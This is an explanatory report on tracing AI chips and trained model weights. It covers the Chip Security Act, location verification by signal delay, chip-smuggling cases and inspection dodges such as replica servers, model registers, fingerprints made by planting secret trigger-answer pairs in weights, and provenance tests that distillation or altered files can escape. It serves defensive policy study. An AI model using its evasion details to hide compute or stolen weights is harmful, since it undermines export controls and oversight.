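The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, concerns where exported chips are, not who owns them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*. The bill would require exported chips to have a "security mechanism" that can show whether someone has diverted them. Companies could meet this requirement with inspections, signed statements or electronic location signals, depending on what the Commerce Department chose. The committee's version did not require manufacturers to build in location tracking or a way to switch chips off, and it allowed Commerce to waive some requirements.

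Congressional leaders have since agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence legislation, which has passed every year for half a century. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that the bill's text changed very little. The leaders also included the AI Overwatch Act, which has provisions against Chinese companies using advanced chips remotely in other countries. The defence package had not passed when Eastland wrote in early December.

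Location signals rely on the speed of light. A trusted server, in Singapore for example, sends a random number to a chip, which signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If the round trip takes less than 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,000 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. A slow connection can only make the chip seem further away than it is. The method fails if someone extracts the key, because another machine could then answer for the chip. It also can't show whether an unplugged chip is in storage, broken or on a ship.

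The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives privately told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

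NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence software supports Foster's account, since it estimates where a chip is partly from how long messages take to reach it. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, explains that customers install the program themselves and that NVIDIA can't use it to disable a chip. Jacobs considers it a weak defence against smuggling because an operator could decline to take part.

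At the end of November, NVIDIA announced that it would make the software compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. It will also inspect some sites in person. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips, but that NVIDIA has not announced any penalty for companies that don't comply.

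Owners may be able to evade inspections. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Laiba Rehman, who says she has no legal expertise, points out that the committee's text calls only for "periodic" audits. She argues that visits must be random or at very short notice, since otherwise an owner can move things before the inspectors arrive. Prosecutors allege that the accused in a March 2026 case used replica servers to fool inspectors, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). An inspector who only counted servers could miss the replicas, but authenticating each chip would probably reveal them.

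The table shows what four of these measures would reveal about 1,000 H100s in different hands.

| Who has the chips | Biden's 2023 order | January 2024 draft | November 2026 rule | Chip Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An American, in a private building in the United States | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| A European renting from an American cloud company in the United States | Nothing | The customer's identity | Nothing | Nothing |
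| A Chinese company renting in Malaysia | Nothing | The customer's identity, if the provider is American | The chip supplier's licence application, if it knows about the customer | The location of newly exported chips |

An American who buys 1,000 chips needs no export licence, and the seller has no general duty to report the sale. Police could still ask NVIDIA or a distributor for its records, but they would first need a reason to suspect someone.

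### What chip smuggling shows about tracing

Chip smuggling is the best available test of how well governments can trace compute, although smugglers have much more reason to hide than someone stockpiling chips lawfully. Estimates of the trade's size vary enormously. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation, estimated from press reports and other public evidence that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

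The Financial Times examined dozens of contracts for sales inside China, along with company filings, and spoke to people who knew about the deals. It concluded that at least $1 billion worth of NVIDIA chips entered the country in three months of 2025, according to PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion*. Sellers asked about $489,000 for a rack. At that price, $1 billion would buy about 16,000 chips if each rack held eight, as standard machines do. NVIDIA said it had no evidence of any diversion.

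C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, traced only $13.4 million worth of chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. C4ADS (2026) used six months of government records and counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned. It says its findings almost certainly understate the problem. The Financial Times' total is about 75 times larger, so documents alone probably reveal only a small part of the trade.

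Criminal cases show how buyers get past the checks. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, pleaded guilty to smuggling chips. The Wire China reports that, according to his plea agreement, he initially agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100s and H200s from Lenovo for about $160 million through his company, Hao Global. Lenovo said he had falsified his identity and paperwork, and that it had treated the deal as an ordinary domestic sale. A purchase of 7,000 chips would have been only 7% of the amount that triggered reporting under Biden's order.

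In November 2025, prosecutors charged four people over a smaller scheme. The four allegedly sent 400 of NVIDIA's older A100 chips to China in two shipments, according to Fortune (2025). Authorities stopped two more shipments, which allegedly included ten supercomputers with H100s and 50 separate H200s.

The largest case concerns Super Micro Computer, an American server maker. Prosecutors allege that its co-founder worked with a company in Southeast Asia and a "rotating cast" of brokers, according to Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026). Exame reports that the intermediary bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say about $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025, though news stories often give the $2.5 billion figure for the whole scheme. These allegations have not been proved in court.

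In all, prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations, which shows that they can reconstruct large purchases afterwards, but nobody knows how many buyers they have missed. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that in May 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would give people who report smuggling 10% to 30% of the resulting fines. Rewards might also expose hidden private stocks, since a person with 1,000 chips would need electricians and technicians who could report them. That would work only if the law made the stock illegal or required its owner to declare it.

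### Megaspeed's missing chips

Megaspeed, a Singaporean neocloud, was NVIDIA's largest customer in Southeast Asia. It imported at least $4.6 billion worth of NVIDIA hardware, including 136,000 chips, from 2023 to November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures relayed by MEXC. Customs records made that count possible, which suggests that compute can be traced as it crosses a border.

Accounts differ on what happened to the chips afterwards. Epoch AI cites Bloomberg reporting that suggests Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres held tens of thousands fewer chips than the company had imported. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in November 2026 that his company had "counted every one". Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Such a gap wouldn't by itself prove smuggling, because a company may have chips in storage or at another site.

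Investigators can use a site's power capacity to estimate roughly how many chips it can run. In April, a landlord in Malaysia ended Megaspeed's contract and gave 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another customer. At about 1.3 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the server, that would run roughly 53,000 H100s, not counting the power needed for cooling. This is well under half as many chips as Megaspeed had imported. But the company used several sites, so investigators would need the power figures for all of them to tell whether any chips were missing.

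Even a complete count of chips would not show who was using them. Megaspeed rented computing power to the Chinese company Alibaba, and NVIDIA described Megaspeed's services as permitted cloud activity. A company in China could therefore have run models on chips that stayed in Malaysia, where a location check would have found nothing wrong.

The American investigation has been slow. The Commerce Department opened it in 2024, asked NVIDIA for sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed in person that June, according to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). NVIDIA stopped selling to the company the same month. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation but had announced no charges by late November 2026. Daily Sabah's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at center of Nvidia crisis* reports that Commerce put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November, so suppliers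 need a licence to sell it American goods.

By then, 17 months had passed since the inspection, even though the case involved one main supplier, detailed customs records and help from the Singaporean police. Someone running a stolen model on rented chips could achieve their aim in a weekend.

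## Could copies of trained models be registered, traced or recalled?

Models are harder to track than chips because anyone who has a model file can copy it at almost no cost and keep the copies on disks that never connect to the internet. A government could list the companies that train large models and the models they declare, but it could not list everyone who holds a copy.

### What registers record

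Proposals for model registers mostly aim to show officials who is building powerful systems. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposes that governments register models above a threshold set slightly higher than GPT-4. Developers would describe each model confidentially but keep the weights and training data. Deploying or using an unregistered model would be illegal, so customers would have a reason to ask for proof of registration.

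That ban would do little against theft, because someone running a stolen copy of a registered model would still be using a registered model. The ban would cover that person only if the register also listed who may run each model, which Hadfield and her co-authors did not propose.

*AI Model Registries* (2024), by McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, including Hadfield, proposed a more detailed design. A model would qualify for registration if its developer trained it with at least 10^26 operations or on at least 10^14 (100 trillion) tokens, or if it used at least 10^12 parameters for each token. Mistral Large 4 uses 52 billion parameters per token, so it would qualify only if Mistral had trained it on at least 100 trillion tokens. But the threshold drops to 10^23 operations for a model that makes it easier to carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, and any large modern model would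 exceed that.

McKernon and colleagues propose requiring developers to register a model before releasing it to the public. They accept that a model could leak earlier, but think registration during development would require far more government staff and cooperation from companies. Their register would therefore leave out unreleased models, which may be the most valuable ones to steal.

China announced a register of algorithms in 2021 and later expanded it to cover generative AI. According to McKernon and colleagues, its main purpose is to manage these systems' effect on public opinion. Companies must file within ten days of launching a service. The 2023 rules on generative AI do not apply to organisations that don't offer their systems to the public in China, so someone who keeps a private collection of models does not have to file.

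New York will register companies instead of models. From 1 January 2027, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* forbids a large frontier developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if it transfers ownership of the model or its details change. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is very little for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) recommends a similar approach, in which the law covers large developers instead of particular models.

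| Register | What it records | Who sees it | Would it reveal a private stock? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 proposal | Each model's size, training methods, training data and known abilities | Government, in confidence | No |
| 2024 proposal | The same, plus compute, security measures, test results and whether the weights are open | Mainly government | No |
| China's filing system | The provider's name, the field of use and a self-assessment | The regulator, which publishes lists of filings | Only if the holder offers a public service |
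| New York's register | The developer's names, addresses, major owners and contacts | A state office, which publishes a list of developers | No |

The United States came closest to recording who holds model weights with President Biden's 2023 executive order, which has since been revoked. The order would have required developers of the largest models to report who owned the weights and how they protected them. The rule applied only to the companies that trained the models, so a buyer of a stolen copy would have had no duty to report it.

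### Marking each recipient's copy

A developer that finds a suspicious model online can tell whose copy leaked if it put a different mark in each recipient's weights beforehand, as Mistral may have done with the watermarked miqu file. These marks differ from text watermarks, which help show that a model wrote a particular passage. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) treats the two separately.

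A common kind of mark is a secret question paired with an unusual answer, like the passphrase Banerjee describes. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) added 24,576 such pairs to an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama. They report that the model performed about as well as before on standard tests, and that earlier schemes could add only about a hundredth as many pairs.

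An unrelated model might give a few of the secret answers by chance, because the researchers chose each answer at random from a small number of plausible but less likely words. With *k* words to choose from and *M* questions, the chance that an unrelated model gets more than *m* answers right is at most exp(−2(*m* − *M*/*k*)²/*M*). With three words, as in the main experiments, the chance of more than 15 matches out of 20 is at most about one in 1,000. For more than 75 out of 100, it is less than one in a million billion.

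A large supply of questions also matters because a developer may have to reveal one to prove its case, and others running the model can then filter it out. Recipients might also compare their copies and work together to avoid detection, but Nasery and colleagues found that more marks made such collusion harder.

The marks also survived better than those of earlier schemes when the researchers trained the marked model further on Alpaca, a standard set of example instructions and answers. A company might train a stolen model much more than that.

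Marking many copies of a model can take a lot of computation. According to *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), most methods need a separate training run for each mark, and one model might need hundreds or thousands of marks. The paper proposes training a single program that turns a description, such as a user's ID, into the required changes to the weights. In *EmbTracker* (2026), which covers organisations that train a model together, the central server changes the numbers that represent a trigger in each participant's copy. This requires no retraining. If a copy leaks, the owner tries each participant's triggers on it until one works.

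A mark identifies the copy that leaked, but not the person who took it. If intruders steal a customer's copy from a host, as they may have done at Fireworks AI, the mark will point to an innocent customer, though the developer will still know where to start investigating. Marks are less useful if someone steals the model from the developer's own servers, unless the developer has also marked its internal copies differently.

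### Testing whether one model comes from another

A developer can also look for signs of a model's origin that nobody deliberately added. The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) calls these signs fingerprints and groups them by whether they are computed from a model's weights, its internal activity or its answers. An investigator needs the model's file to compute a fingerprint from its weights, but can usually get one from its answers by sending questions to a service that runs the model.

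The strongest results come from comparing weights. Before training starts, a developer fills the model with random numbers, so the units in each layer have no natural order. Training normally leaves each unit in its place. Based on this, *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in another. Most paired units are in the same position if one model derives from the other, but positions match only by chance if the two were trained separately.

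The researchers tried the test on all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the same design. It identified all 69 related pairs, with matches so close that they would be extremely unlikely between unrelated models. One of the related models had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used for the original. The test also linked miqu to Llama 2, which is consistent with Mistral's account of how it made miqu.

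To check for false alarms, Zhu and colleagues trained two nearly identical models on the same data from different random starting points. They tested the pair at four stages of training, and none of the results came close to those for related models. They designed a second test for model files that someone has altered to hide their origin. This test has no mathematical guarantee on its false-alarm rate, but it separated related from unrelated models in all their trials, even after they had retrained individual layers from scratch.

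Neither test would detect a distilled copy. Zhu and colleagues treat a model trained on another model's answers as independent if it began with its own random starting weights. A developer that suspects distillation therefore needs other evidence, such as the account records that Anthropic cited against three Chinese companies.

People who run a stolen model as a service may never release the model file. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test such a service using the order of the original training data. Models memorize text from late in training better than text from earlier. The developer measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to passages from the training data, and checks whether it is higher for later passages. If the developer shuffled the data before training, an unrelated model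 should show no such pattern.

The researchers tested more than 40 further-trained versions of open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, the chance of finding a pattern that strong in an unrelated model was at most about one in 100 million. The method requires a record of the order of the training data, which police or a hosting site would have to get from the developer.

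Kuditipudi and colleagues can also identify a model from a few hundred tokens of text it generated, without querying it. But the developer first has to repeat the last part of training, perhaps 1% of the total, several times with the data in different orders. For a model that cost $78 million to train, the reported figure for GPT-4, each repetition would cost about $780,000.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a way to test, without training records, whether one model was derived from another. The researchers gave the suspect model and its possible parent random short prompts, counted how often the two chose the same next token, and compared that rate with the rate for unrelated models. Across more than 600 models, 90 to 95% of the matches they reported were correct, and they found 80 to 90% of the real matches.

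This is accurate enough to choose which services to investigate, but not to prove theft by itself. Five to ten of every 100 accusations would be wrong, and that share would rise if investigators searched thousands of services and only a few ran stolen models. The largest model tested had 4 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have. Nikolić and colleagues also assumed that nobody was trying to hide a model's origin, but a thief would have good reason to hide it.

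All these methods require access to the suspect file, a service that runs it or text generated with it, so they can't find a copy that someone keeps at home if neither the file nor its output ever leaves the house.

### What happens after a host removes a model

Once copies of a model are in other hands, sites such as Hugging Face can delete the ones they host, but copies on private disks would remain. A cloud company can refuse to run a model it recognises. However, it often can't see what a customer is running, especially with confidential computing, which protects a thief's work from inspection just as it protects a developer's weights.

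The best-documented removal took place at Civitai, a site where people share image models. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) identified more than 34,000 downloadable models for making images of identifiable people, the overwhelming majority of them on Civitai. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site announced a ban on such models in May 2025, partly because of new laws and pressure from its payment processors. By July, users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face in an organised effort to preserve them, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

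The 5,000 models equal about 15% of the number in the earlier study. However, the two counts may not cover the same models, and users may have saved others elsewhere. The ban probably made many of the models harder for a casual visitor to find, but Civitai announced it in advance, which gave people time to make copies. A host that wants to remove a leaked model would do better to delete it without notice.

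Hosts also apply their rules unevenly. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* found that Hugging Face had taken down models imitating China's president but still hosted very similar ones of the American president.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) provides the largest count of repackaged models. It found 3,471 open-weight models on Hugging Face with their safeguards removed, and 8,164 compressed versions, or about 2.4 for each original. 10a Labs concludes that deleting an original doesn't remove the model, because copies remain under other accounts and on other sites such as Ollama.

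Their figures also suggest that a host could remove many copies quickly, because three accounts had published 52% of the compressed versions. One of those accounts, which had published 11%, has disappeared from Hugging Face since the researchers collected their data. The average of 2.4 versions per original is misleading, because about 1,800 of the total were versions of one producer's 192 models. The other originals averaged about 1.9 versions each, and some may have had none.

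Nobody appears to have measured how long a model remains available after a host removes it. 10a Labs inferred from the number of copies that models persist, but did not follow removed models over time. Many of the models it counted were also small enough, at 3 to 8 billion parameters, to store and run on a laptop. A leaked model the size of Mistral Large 4 might disappear from public sites more easily, because few people have 610 GB of free storage and a connection fast enough to share it.

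A host could also try to stop people from uploading a deleted model again. It can recognise an exact copy by its checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents, but a compressed or further-trained version has a different checksum. A weight comparison like the one by Zhu and colleagues could catch many of these versions, but the host would need the original weights, and giving it a closed model's weights would create another copy that could be stolen. The developer could more safely download suspicious uploads and run the comparison itself.

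### Objections to registers and marks

The burden of registration depends heavily on the computing threshold. Small developers would rarely reach 10^26 operations, which would cost about $235 million in chip rent. But 10^23 operations would cost about $235,000, which a small company training a model to test software security could afford. McKernon and colleagues try to limit the work by letting developers register similar models together and update their entries only twice a year. Even so, a small company would have to describe its training data and security to the government, and a hacker who broke into the register could learn which companies had the weakest protection.

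A register that revealed private stockpiles of models would have to include everyone who downloads a powerful open-weight model. Most of these people are doing nothing wrong, and a government could use the list to find critics who rely on private models to avoid surveillance. Collectors who already had the files could choose not to report them.

Individual marks raise similar concerns if hosts put them in public downloads. *Prompt2Fingerprint* suggests that marks could record a user's identity and licence terms. A host could then trace a misused file to the account that downloaded it, but could also identify a researcher who gave a journalist a copy. And if every download were different, users could no longer compare checksums to check their copies for tampering. Marks are easier to justify when a developer gives a closed model to a few companies that have agreed to the marking.

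Hadfield and colleagues concede that most or all of the people who register will mean no harm. They still consider a register useful, because anyone who avoids registering may deserve closer attention from the police. The argument works for a company that trains a large model, because some of its chip suppliers, staff or customers would notice that it hadn't registered, but not for someone who keeps a stolen model on a disk at home.
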